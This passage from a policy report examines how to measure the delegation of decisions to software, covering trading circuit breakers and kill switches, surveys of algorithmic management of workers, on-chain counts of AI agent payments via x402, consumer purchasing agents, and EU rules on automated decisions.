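At 2:45 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and then rose. Some individual shares kept trading at absurd prices, from one cent to $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

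Researchers still dispute how much that one sale mattered. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market with orders he meant to cancel, and US authorities said he had contributed to the crash. On either account, people briefly lost control of prices, and nothing suggests that the share of algorithmic trading had jumped that day. The European reports would classify the large sale as a person's investment decision executed by an algorithm, and a person also made the dangerous choice to sell without a price limit.

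Software also stopped the fall, since no trader could have understood the problem and agreed on a pause in time. People had kept some control by deciding beforehand when trading should stop. Eurex, a German derivatives exchange with an interest in the question, blamed the way US markets were organised and noted that European exchanges had long had safeguards for individual shares. From June 2010, US exchanges introduced five-minute pauses for large companies' shares that moved 10% within five minutes, and they later replaced these with limits on how far a price could move. These circuit breakers gave people more control over crashes without requiring less algorithmic trading. But they can misfire, as on 24 August 2015, when they halted trading more than 1,200 times and made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares.

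Firms also need to be able to stop their own programs, often with a kill switch that cancels all of an algorithm's orders. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading firm, installed new software on seven of its eight servers and left old code running on the eighth. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market. Knight's staff first removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made things worse. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its staff had the authority to stop the program but couldn't find the fault quickly enough to do so.

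A third case prompted part of ESMA's briefing. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally entered an order for $444 billion. According to the UK regulators that fined the bank, its controls blocked $255 billion and let the other $189 billion through to an algorithm, which began selling the shares in small pieces. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and share prices in the Nordic countries fell sharply.

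ESMA's briefing distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops any order beyond a set price, value or volume, and a trader may not override it or get around it by splitting the order. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold. The trader may dismiss the warning, preferably only through a deliberate step such as retyping the order. Hard blocks are compulsory for firms that trade with algorithms. Firms that rent their software must also be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

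These cases suggest that a high share of algorithmic trading is weak evidence that humans have lost control. It would be more useful to know how quickly firms can halt an algorithm, who can override a hard block and how often those blocks stop an order. Even if these controls work well, the delegation may be hard to reverse. A firm can stop a single algorithm in seconds, but if professional trading without algorithms is now rare, stopping all of them would nearly close the market.

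### What regulators know about AI in finance

Learning systems could weaken these safeguards if many firms relied on the same model and their programs all sold at once. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, looked at how authorities could watch for such risks. It surveyed its members and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

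A large majority collected some data on the use of AI, but they defined AI differently. Some used the definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, or the one in the EU AI Act, while others used their own or had none. Firms also classified similar models differently. One bank might report a model it had bought and modified as a supplier's, while another might report such a model as its own.

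Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none collected it more often. Many relied on voluntary surveys, which can miss firms that choose not to answer. Only a few collected data on whether AI was making firms trade alike.

The FSB proposed dozens of possible indicators, most of which measure how widely firms use AI or how much they depend on suppliers. Two come close to measuring delegation. One is how autonomous AI models are in important markets, including trading, lending and the allocation of investments. The other is how much firms rely on automated decisions and how much they keep a person involved. The FSB did not define a scale for either, so two regulators could collect the same indicator and be unable to compare their results.

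Dependence on suppliers is easier to measure. The FSB cited surveys by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which outside companies implemented 33% of financial firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most commonly named model providers accounted for 44% of all the providers firms named, up from 18%. These figures show a growing reliance on a few companies, but not how much control firms have delegated, because a model that drafts emails and a model that approves loans each count as one use.

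The FSB found no direct indicators for measuring the risk that AI systems would make firms trade alike, and little evidence so far that this risk had affected markets. One study it cited, by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, needed no reports from firms. It compared trading when ChatGPT was working with trading during its outages, and found differences in volume, in how much returns varied and in the gap between buying and selling prices. This method can show that investors depend on a tool even if none of them has reported using it, but not whether the tool was choosing their trades or only summarising the news.

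## Algorithmic management: surveys of software that directs workers

Researchers who want to know how many management decisions about staff are made by software have to ask people, because nobody records those decisions the way a financial exchange records every order it receives.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. Warehouses and delivery platforms offer simple examples.

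- Assigning: an app offers an order to the courier who can reach the restaurant soonest.
- Monitoring: a handheld scanner records how long a warehouse worker takes between one item and the next.
- Evaluating: software ranks the warehouse's workers by items collected per hour.
- Paying: the app sets the fee for each delivery according to distance and demand.
- Disciplining: the app suspends a courier whose customer rating falls below a threshold.

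None of this requires AI, since a fixed rule can rank workers or suspend an account. Unlike the other examples, the scanner only collects data. Surveys differ on whether they count such tools, and this strongly affects their results.

### What employers report

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) presents the OECD's survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The OECD asked managers whether their firms provided any of 15 kinds of tool. Four kinds instruct workers, for example by allocating schedules. Seven monitor workers, tracking anything from working time to the tone of phone calls. The other four evaluate workers by setting targets, keeping a leaderboard, or rewarding or sanctioning performance. The OECD counted a firm as an adopter if it provided at least one of these tools.

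The shares below come from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a summary of the results.

| Firms in | Any tool | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

Almost every US firm that has any of the tools has all three types. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76% of US managers reported that their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often had three to five. US firms may buy software that bundles these functions, or US managers may have interpreted the questions more broadly.

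Across all six countries, fewer firms had software for sanctioning poor performance (14%) than for rewarding good performance (23%).

The OECD's definition includes software that only partly automates a manager's task, and software that collects data on workers without processing it. A firm that uses only a digital clocking-in system therefore counts as an adopter. The OECD attributes the high overall adoption rates it found to this broad definition.

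### What workers report

*Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of workers instead. The survey, conducted for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, covered 70,316 people of working age in all 27 EU countries between October 2024 and January 2025. Interviewers called random mobile numbers and asked whether "automatic" systems, with little or no human input, sometimes did things that managers typically do.

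| What the software does | Share of EU workers |
|---|---|
| Allocates their shifts or working hours | 24% |
| Allocates their tasks | 21% |
| Awards them points, prizes or stars | 13% |
| Ranks them against colleagues | 12% |
| Gives them instructions they must follow | 10% |
| Could cancel their shifts if their rating fell too low | 7% |
| Sets the speed of their work | 5% |
| Uses customer ratings to allocate their work | 4% |

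Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues counted monitoring separately and found it more common, with 37% of workers saying that a digital system records their hours. The 7% in the table refers to a power that software holds, whether or not it has ever cancelled a shift, so the figure is closer to a stock than a flow.

The average worker reported about one of these eight practices. Workers whose only digital tool was a phone, tablet or similar device reported 1.62 on average, while those who used computers, mobile devices and AI reported 0.87. The AI was mostly chatbots that workers had chosen to use. AI adoption is therefore a poor proxy for delegated management, because it would lead researchers to study office staff who use chatbots instead of drivers who work from a phone.

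The survey's headline figure also depends heavily on which categories of workers are counted. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) sorts workers by how many kinds of monitoring and algorithmic management they are subject to. It classes 2% as "fully platformised", meaning subject to all the main kinds. Including the partial categories brings the total to 60%.

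### Why the answers differ

The choice of countries explains little of the gap between the two surveys. In Germany, 78% of firms had at least one tool, but only 23% of workers said software allocated their hours. The figures for Spain were 78% and 32%, for France 81% and 27%, and for Italy 76% and 20%.

A firm counts as an adopter even if only its warehouse uses the tool. The OECD also included monitoring and software that only supports a manager, whereas the Joint Research Centre's questions on algorithmic management covered systems that act with little or no human input. A program that suggests a roster for a manager to correct would therefore count under the OECD's definition but, strictly, not under the Joint Research Centre's.

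Workers can be wrong about this as well. They may not know that software wrote the roster their manager sent, or they may see their shifts in an app and assume that software chose them when a manager had typed them in. Workers were asked whether their shifts were "automatically allocated" via a digital device such as a smartphone or app, which makes the second mistake more likely.

Another survey suggests that answers depend heavily on a question's wording. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, asked workers in 2024 whether a computer program determined when they had to work. Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that 10% said it did to a large or some extent, less than half the Joint Research Centre's 24%. The two surveys' figures for tasks were closer, at 16% and 21%. The newest publication, Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (October 2026),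 also uses the 2024 answers. It excludes the self-employed and reports shares of 19% for monitoring performance, 18% for allocating tasks and 10% for setting hours.

Estimates based on employers vary even more. Desmarais (2025), in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, reported on a study by the research agency Visionary Analytics for the European Commission. The article's photo caption gave the OECD's figure of eight in ten companies. The Commission's study covered developments only up to September 2023 (European Commission, *Study exploring the context, challenges, opportunities, and trends in algorithmic management*, 2025), but adoption is unlikely to have tripled in a year. The gap is more likely due to different definitions.

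Trends are just as uncertain. In a pilot survey in 2022–23, slightly more than 10% of German workers and almost 20% of Spanish workers said that a digital device automatically allocated their shifts or hours. Two years later the shares were 23% and 32%. Some of that increase may reflect a change in method, because interviewers met people face to face in the pilot and telephoned them in the later survey. The share of workers who reported using no digital tools also fell, from about a third to 8%, and Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues attribute most of that drop to a reworded question. They kept the core questions on algorithmic management, so some of the growth in automatic scheduling may be real.

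### How 90% can become 2%

Adoption can differ greatly from delegation, as a hypothetical economy of 100 firms with 100 workers each illustrates. Managers have ten decisions a month to make about each worker: four weekly rosters and six other matters, such as a leave request or a change of duties. That makes 100,000 decisions a month.

Ten of the firms use no software to manage staff. Sixty have only a digital clocking-in system. In twenty, software proposes every roster and a manager approves it. In the last ten, software sets the rosters for half the workers and no manager is involved.

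| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use some tool | 90% |
| Workers whose rosters software proposes or sets | 25% |
| Workers whose rosters software sets alone | 5% |
| Decisions that software proposes or makes | 10% |
| Decisions that software makes alone | 2% |

An employer survey like the OECD's would report 90%. A survey of workers could find between 5% and 25%, depending on whether workers in the twenty firms knew that a manager approved their rosters. Software has real authority over 10% of decisions if those managers approve everything unread, and closer to 2% if they check each roster properly.

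If the sixty firms with clocking-in systems let software set all their rosters, the share of decisions that software makes alone would rise from 2% to 26%, but the employer survey would still report 90%. The OECD's US figure, like the share of trading that counts as algorithmic under ESMA's definition, is already too high to rise much with further delegation. Even the share of decisions gives setting a week's roster the same weight as dismissing a worker.

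### Can managers follow and override the software?

In the OECD's survey, 60% of managers who use these tools said the tools had improved their decisions. They credited better information, greater speed and more autonomy. The same software may leave their workers with less control, as happened to the loan officers at the hypothetical bank.

Nearly two-thirds of these managers also reported at least one problem. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. The other 73% did not necessarily understand the logic, since some may never have had to explain a decision to the person it affected.

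Nearly 90% of managers said their firms had some safeguard, such as written guidelines, audits, a complaints channel or consultation with workers. These answers show that a procedure exists but not how often managers override the software, so a firm whose managers correct a fifth of the software's rosters looks the same as one whose managers correct none.

Eurofound measured control more directly by asking workers whether they could dispute an automated decision. About 26% said a computer program decided some elements of their work. Just over half of them, or 15% of all workers, said there was a clear procedure for raising a disagreement. So about one worker in nine has a program deciding part of the job and knows of no clear way to object.

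The number of automated practices is a poor guide to how much freedom a worker has lost. In the Joint Research Centre's data, its correlation with worker autonomy is −0.05, so it accounts for about 0.25 per cent of the variation in autonomy. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues call this an initial exploration that does not yet allow for differences between countries and sectors.

The type of practice seems to matter more. Workers who are physically monitored and given automated instructions, a common combination in transport, tend to have more stress and less autonomy. Eurofound found that job strain was most strongly linked to automated scheduling and performance monitoring, and least to automated task allocation. In a study of Swedish warehouse workers published by FEPS, a centre-left European policy foundation, those under more algorithmic control felt they had less autonomy. These findings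 don't establish that the software caused the differences, since firms may automate the management of jobs that were already strictly controlled.

### What platforms must disclose

Delivery and ride-hailing platforms will soon have to put more on record. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to bring its rules into national law. The rules on algorithms protect self-employed couriers as well as employees. Platforms must disclose in writing

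- whether they use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them, and what data the systems use;
- which categories of decision the systems "take or support";
- the main factors in those decisions and how much each one counts;
- the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment.

Workers receive this information by their first working day, and their representatives receive it before a system comes into use. National authorities can ask for it at any time. Platforms must also tell authorities and representatives how many people work through the platform, by level of activity and contractual status, and normally update these figures every six months. On request, platforms must also provide the average weekly hours and income of those who work regularly.

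An authority could add up the headcounts, although it would count a courier twice if they used two apps. The total would be a poor measure of delegation because the directive defines a platform partly by its use of automated systems, so the share of platforms using them is 100% by definition.

Authorities could not combine the statements about decisions into a total. The statements would describe each system in detail, but platforms do not have to report how many decisions the software made or how many of those a person changed. A platform whose software assigns every order and one whose software only advises a dispatcher could both write that automated systems "take or support" the assignment of work.

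The directive does more to protect human control than to measure it. Platforms must employ enough trained people with the authority to override automated decisions, and may not punish them for doing so. A worker can ask for a review of a serious decision, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. Platforms don't have to publish the share of reviews that end in a reversal, which would be a useful statistic even though it would cover only contested decisions.

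Only a human may suspend or close an account, so the delegated share of these decisions is formally zero. But an employee might approve a long list of suspensions generated by software, and the same problem arises when officials sign decisions drafted by AI. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their systems every two years, with workers' representatives involved, which could reveal such habits.

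The directive also bans some monitoring, including of private conversations and of people who are not working. The ban matters for online platform work, where three-quarters of workers surveyed by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority reported constant time tracking, and half reported that platforms monitored their screens.

### Should the rules cover everyone?

Most workers directed by software are not platform workers. The EU AI Act treats some AI systems for managing workers as high-risk, but much of the software that directs workers is not AI. The European Trade Union Confederation therefore wants a separate directive. Its confederal secretary, Tea Jarc, told Desmarais that many unions lack the expertise to bargain over algorithms. One union federation counted only 23 collective agreements in Europe that mentioned algorithmic management.

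The European Parliament took up the idea in 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) published a study to help Parliament's employment committee prepare a request for legislation, and Parliament then adopted a resolution asking the Commission to propose rules for workplaces in general. Under these rules, employers would have to tell workers about algorithmic management systems, and only people could decide to hire, dismiss or discipline someone. Parliament cannot propose the law itself, but the Commission's president had already promised an initiative on the subject.

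BusinessEurope (2023), which represents national business federations, had set out employers' objections before Parliament made its request. It asked the Commission to leave companies room to develop their own responsible approaches and to take account of what employers and unions were already agreeing. It warned that uncertainty about regulation discourages firms from adopting AI, and preferred a code of ethical principles that could change over time.

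Employers can cite the OECD's finding that nearly 90% of managers work at firms that already have safeguards, and unions can cite its finding that many managers still see problems. Neither finding shows how well the safeguards work. To measure that, firms would have to record how often managers change the software's decisions. A general law that only repeated the platform rules' phrase "take or support" would add little to the evidence.

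## Payments made by AI agents: four counts of one payment system

Some payments made by AI agents are recorded on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read, so outsiders can count them without a survey or a disclosure rule. This should make them easy to measure. The most widely used system for such payments is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025.

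### How an x402 payment works

A developer gives an agent a wallet with a small budget, and the agent spends it on whatever a task requires, such as live data, computing power or an answer from a more capable model. The agent doesn't ask a person to approve each purchase, as Grigera Naón explains in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026). One purchase goes roughly like this:

1. The agent's software asks a server for something, such as the latest price of copper.
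2. The server replies with the code 402, which means "Payment Required", and states a price and an address to pay.
3. The software signs an authorisation to transfer that amount and repeats its request with the signature attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that processes x402 payments, checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee.
5. The server sends the copper price.

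The money is nearly always USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. Engineers reserved the code 402 for web payments in the 1990s, but card fees made tiny payments uneconomic. Most x402 payments now run on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started. More than 87% of the x402 payments on Base are for less than ten cents.

### Four totals

Three companies have published totals, and each has a commercial interest in the subject. Visa paid for a study with the data firm Artemis, *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up* (July 2026). Visa runs a card network, belongs to the foundation that now looks after x402, and contributed to another payment system for software. Chainalysis, whose count Grigera Naón reported, and TRM Labs both sell tools for monitoring blockchain payments. TRM's analysis, *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), ends with a call for "agentic compliance", which is close to what the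 company sells.

University researchers Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted every x402 payment they could identify on the Base blockchain between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. They also made a rougher count for a second blockchain, Solana.

| Source | Counted up to | Blockchains | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Artemis | 21 April 2026 | Mainly Base, Solana and Polygon | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
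| Ling and colleagues | 23 June 2026 | Base | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | 23 June 2026 | Solana | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Chainalysis | Third quarter of 2026 | Base | Over 138 million | Not reported |
| Hodge (TRM Labs) | September 2026 | Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |

The raw totals agree fairly well. On Base, the totals from Chainalysis and from Ling and colleagues differ by about 1%. Ling and colleagues counted 186 million payments worth $53 million across two blockchains, close to TRM's figures, although TRM covered a longer period and a third blockchain.

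Visa's figures are lower mainly because Artemis removed payments that it identified as tests or as people paying themselves. The remaining payments average about 14 cents. Visa's summary gives the average as "a fraction of a cent", which is inconsistent with its own totals. Payments on Visa's cards total roughly $14 trillion a year, about a million times the adjusted x402 total.

Other figures are much harder to reconcile. According to CryptoRank, Artemis put the total so far at more than $335 million in December 2025 and judged that 81% of it was artificial. The remaining 19%, about $64 million, is still more than TRM's unfiltered total nine months later. A running total can't shrink, so Artemis and TRM must have used different counting rules.

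Those rules matter because the exchange between the software and the server happens off the blockchain. As *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out, the ledger shows only an authorised transfer of USDC, identical to transfers unrelated to x402. Analysts identify x402 payments by checking whether a known facilitator submitted the transfer. Ling and colleagues found 140.3 million authorised transfers on Base, worth $772 million. Restricting the count to 30 known facilitators removed less than 3% of the transfers but 94% of their value.

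Some figures are out of date. In July 2026 the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) cited 75 million x402 transactions worth $24 million in "a recent 30-day period". Ling and colleagues counted only about 145,500 payments a day on Base in the first half of 2026, or some 4.4 million a month. Only late 2025 comes close to 75 million, with 64 million payments on Base in November alone. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that a meeting of lawyers and industry representatives had already heard in June that volumes had "materially tapered off".

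### Payments that cost almost nothing to make

In November 2025, three wallets on the Base blockchain paid themselves 27.1 million times. All three stopped within the same two seconds. These payments moved no money to anyone else, but they make up a fifth of all the payments Ling and colleagues counted on Base over nine months.

A second operator, working on a larger scale, put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets, which then made 31.6 million payments to a single address. That address received about $416,000 and returned 98% of it to the wallet that had supplied the money. The operator's net cost was $6,917.

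Public rankings list x402 services by number of payments, and some cryptocurrencies are promoted by citing that number, so people have a reason to raise it. The facilitators pay the network fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments, or about a quarter of a cent each. When the largest facilitator began charging for its service on 1 January 2026, the number of payments began its largest sustained fall, but some large operators wound down in the same month, and the study doesn't separate the two causes.

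To find out how much was real, Ling and colleagues traced where each wallet's money came from and where the recipient's money went, then sorted the payments on Base into three groups.

| Group | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of wallets | 21% | 54% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 64% | 17% |
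| Unattributed: the recipient is outside any group the researchers could link to the payer | 15% | 29% |

The internal payments may be genuine, since a company might hold wallets for thousands of real customers and use x402 for its own bookkeeping. The researchers exclude only the fictitious group with certainty, which leaves at most $20.3 million of independent spending. For a lower bound, they could trace only $187,861 of the unattributed money to services listed in x402's main public catalogue. The true figure could be anywhere between these two amounts, and the higher is 108 times the lower.

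This comparison also casts doubt on Visa's adjusted count of 109.6 million. Even if every payment on Solana were genuine, removing the fictitious and internal payments on Base would leave only about 70 million. Artemis probably kept many payments that Ling and colleagues would class as internal.

The trend is as unreliable as the level. On Base, the number of wallets making payments fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 14,581 in January 2026, while average payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832. Someone tracking payments between October and November would have reported that agents' spending had risen sharply, even though the number of paying wallets fell by a third that month.

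Chainalysis reports two other signs of growth. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes, and about 90% of active wallets now receive another deposit within 30 days, up from 71%. Grigera Naón takes this to mean that developers are using agents for everyday work. They may be, but an operator cycling its own money would also fund wallets repeatedly and spend the money immediately. In one group that Ling and colleagues traced, the money came back 16 seconds after it was sent.

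Counts of what is on offer have the same weakness. Developers are publishing a growing number of payment tools for agents, and the catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base in June 2026. Those listings led to only 811 separate recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

### An agent or a script?

Suppose a company pays a tenth of a cent every hour for a weather forecast. An AI agent might have compared several forecasters and chosen this one, or a programmer might have written a simple script that repeats the purchase until someone turns it off. The ledger would show the same payer, recipient, amount and times in both cases, because x402 requires a valid signature but doesn't check what produced it.

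Analysts deal with this in very different ways. The data platform Dune puts all x402 payments in a table of "agentic payments" and classifies them as commerce with high confidence. TRM tries to separate the agents out. Hodge begins with the full $52.7 million and removes

- payments from an address to itself;
- bulk payments that come from only one or two payers;
- payments to sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers.

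About half the money, $25.6 million, passes all three filters. Some of that may still be artificial. For example, the operator with 337 wallets would pass them if TRM counts each wallet as a separate buyer.

Hodge then applies two tests to the payers. A payer passes the permissive test if a facilitator submitted the payments, they averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. To pass the strict test, the payer must also have made such payments for months and either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller.

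| | Share of the $25.6 million | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive test | 7.5% | $1.9 million |
| Strict test | 0.6% | $0.15 million |

So between 0.3% and 3.6% of the money that went through x402 looks like agents' spending. Hodge also estimates agents' spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which is consistent with the strict test.

The true number of agents could be higher than even the permissive figure, because the test requires payment amounts to vary. Many services charge a fixed price per request, so an ordinary agent that relies on one of them pays the same amount every time. Hodge acknowledges that the test would misclassify such an agent as a script. The test would also miss an agent whose purchases average two dollars, and the earlier filters would remove an agent that is among a new seller's first nine customers. The strict test also excludes any agent that began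 work last month.

The tests can also misclassify scripts as agents. A script that buys from a service with changing prices passes the permissive test, and it passes the strict one if it has also run for months and uses two services. The register doesn't reliably show which payers are agents, because registration is voluntary and nobody verifies who owns an agent. A commercial tracker, ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, linked only 584 of 39,843 paying addresses (1.5%) to a named agent.

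Ling and colleagues also measured how much each payer's activity rose and fell over the day, on a scale where zero means a constant rate. The typical payer in the fictitious group scored 0.08, and the typical customer of a catalogue service scored 0.79. Software can run around the clock, so the daily rhythm suggests that people triggered much of the genuine spending. They may have done so by giving an agent a task or by using an app that buys data in the background, but the timing can't show which.

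Seven people also labelled a sample of 500 payers by hand, and the researchers trained statistical models on the labels. The models classified 88% of the payers in the unattributed group as behaving like artificial ones. But real agents, like fake customers, are automated, fast and repetitive, and Ling and colleagues warn that both the labellers and the models may have relied on a stereotype.

Trading firms in the EU have to state whether a person or an algorithm made an investment decision, but nobody has to state this for an x402 payment. Even confirmed agent payments can involve different degrees of delegation, because some wallets still ask a person to approve each transfer. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* describes this step as an obstacle to autonomous payments. It is also unclear whether each payment should count as a separate act of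 delegation. If a developer gives an agent $5 to research a market and it buys 5,000 pieces of data at a tenth of a cent each, the ledger shows 5,000 payments, but the developer may think of them as one delegated job. Counting budgets would fit that view better, and would give a stock (budgets open at a given time) instead of a flow (payments made over a period).

### Purchases for consumers

Visa distinguishes these tiny payments between programs from purchases an agent makes for a person, such as a flight or a subscription. Purchases for a person resemble ordinary online shopping and mostly suit cards, so card networks, banks and shops hold the records, which outsiders can't read.

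The first difficulty is deciding what counts. Munday (2026), in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes four stages that Visa expects shoppers to go through. The post offers no estimate of how many purchases have reached each one. Applied to printer ink, the stages look like this:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
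| Recommending | The agent compares cartridges; the person buys one |
| Initiating | The agent prepares the payment; the person verifies it |
| Transacting | The agent reorders whenever the ink runs low, within rules the person has set |
| Orchestrating | The agent handles the whole process, including dealing with other agents |

The first stage is AI-assisted shopping, and in the last two the agent completes the purchase. The second could go in either category, like the case of the officer at the hypothetical bank who approves the software's offers. ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, belonged in the second stage because the shopper had to confirm each order. According to Clifford Chance's account of the June 2026 meeting, OpenAI had withdrawn it, while Splunk's *The Agent Economy* reports that it was narrowed to large retailers. A count of "purchases through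 ChatGPT" would have included Instant Checkout orders even though a person made every final decision.

Card networks have begun to label agents. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent attaches a digital signature to its requests to a shop's website, and the signature identifies the agent and indicates whether it is browsing or paying. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent its own substitute for the customer's card number, so the bank can recognise the agent's payments. Munday notes that such schemes are inconsistent with one another, so adding up the two networks' labels might not give a meaningful total. The labels also cover only agents that take part. If an agent logs in to a shop as its user and pays with the card saved there, the transaction can look like any other purchase.

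In December 2025 Visa said that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases initiated by agents. Its summary of the 2026 study gives detailed totals for blockchain payments but no number for agents' card purchases.

Far more people have access to a purchasing agent now. The personal agents Muse, from Meta, and Dots, from OpenAI, became available in the autumn of 2026. Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's "Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy". Dots can buy things through accounts that the user connects, and OpenAI extended it to its $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, according to Fortune's "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse". Account numbers measure how many people could delegate a purchase, but they don't distinguish people who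 use Muse only to compare prices from people who let it do their weekly shopping.

Merchants might fill the gap, but most can't yet. Only 23% can clearly identify both AI-driven visits and AI-driven purchases, according to PYMNTS's *How 23% of Merchants Captured Retail’s Next Agentic Commerce Advantage* (2026). The term "AI-driven" is also broad, and could include a customer who followed a chatbot's link and then chose and paid alone.

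A better record would include what the person allowed the agent to do. Participants at the June meeting contrasted the instruction "if I board a train, pay for it", which leaves the agent almost nothing to decide, with "find me the best price", which leaves it a lot to decide. They also asked what should happen when a shopper sets a limit of £200 and the agent finds the product for £202.

Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 and later handed it to an industry standards body. The protocol can record whether a shopper approved an exact purchase or left the final decision to an agent. In its original design, a shopper who is present signs a "cart mandate" for exact items at an exact price. A shopper who wants the agent to buy later, unattended, signs an "intent mandate" that sets conditions such as a maximum price. The ratio of intent mandates to cart mandates would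 show how often people let an agent make the final decision, which counts of x402 payments cannot show. The ratio would cover only purchases made under Google's protocol, and the companies holding the mandates would have to agree to publish the numbers.

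## Government and court decisions drafted by AI

When an AI system writes a decision and an official signs it, the signature shows that the official had formal authority. It doesn't show who had real authority, because it looks the same whether or not the official read the draft.

### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents.

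The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). It concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

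The Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the result. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. It also worried about a loophole if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't have the information.

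Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that it was undisputed that Article 22 covers the granting of credit and that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically. The harder question was whether a score could be a decision, and the answer depended on what banks do with it. This test is useful for counting delegated decisions because it is based on how much people rely on the software rather than on who signs the decision.

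But the Court did not say how much reliance is enough, so it is unclear whether the hypothetical bank's officer, who followed the software in 190 of 200 cases, would count as drawing strongly on it. A court can hear evidence about how much one bank relies on its software, but nobody gathers such evidence for a whole country.

The test could apply well beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection regulator said that AI systems often do similar preparatory work, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. The loophole argument is weaker when the software and the official belong to the same ministry, since the ministry can be made to explain both. The key question is then whether the official's review is real. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change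 the decision.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), which opposes the change. Under the proposal, a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text circulating among member states appeared to drop this change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026. They must now negotiate with the European Parliament.

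Even a strong Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals. A government could have AI write every aviation safety rule without coming near it.

### What public registers count

Some governments publish lists of the AI systems they use. The US federal inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, about half.

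Even the growth rate is uncertain. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives roughly 2,133 uses for 2024, which would make the increase 69% instead of 105%. It also attributes part of the increase to expanded reporting.

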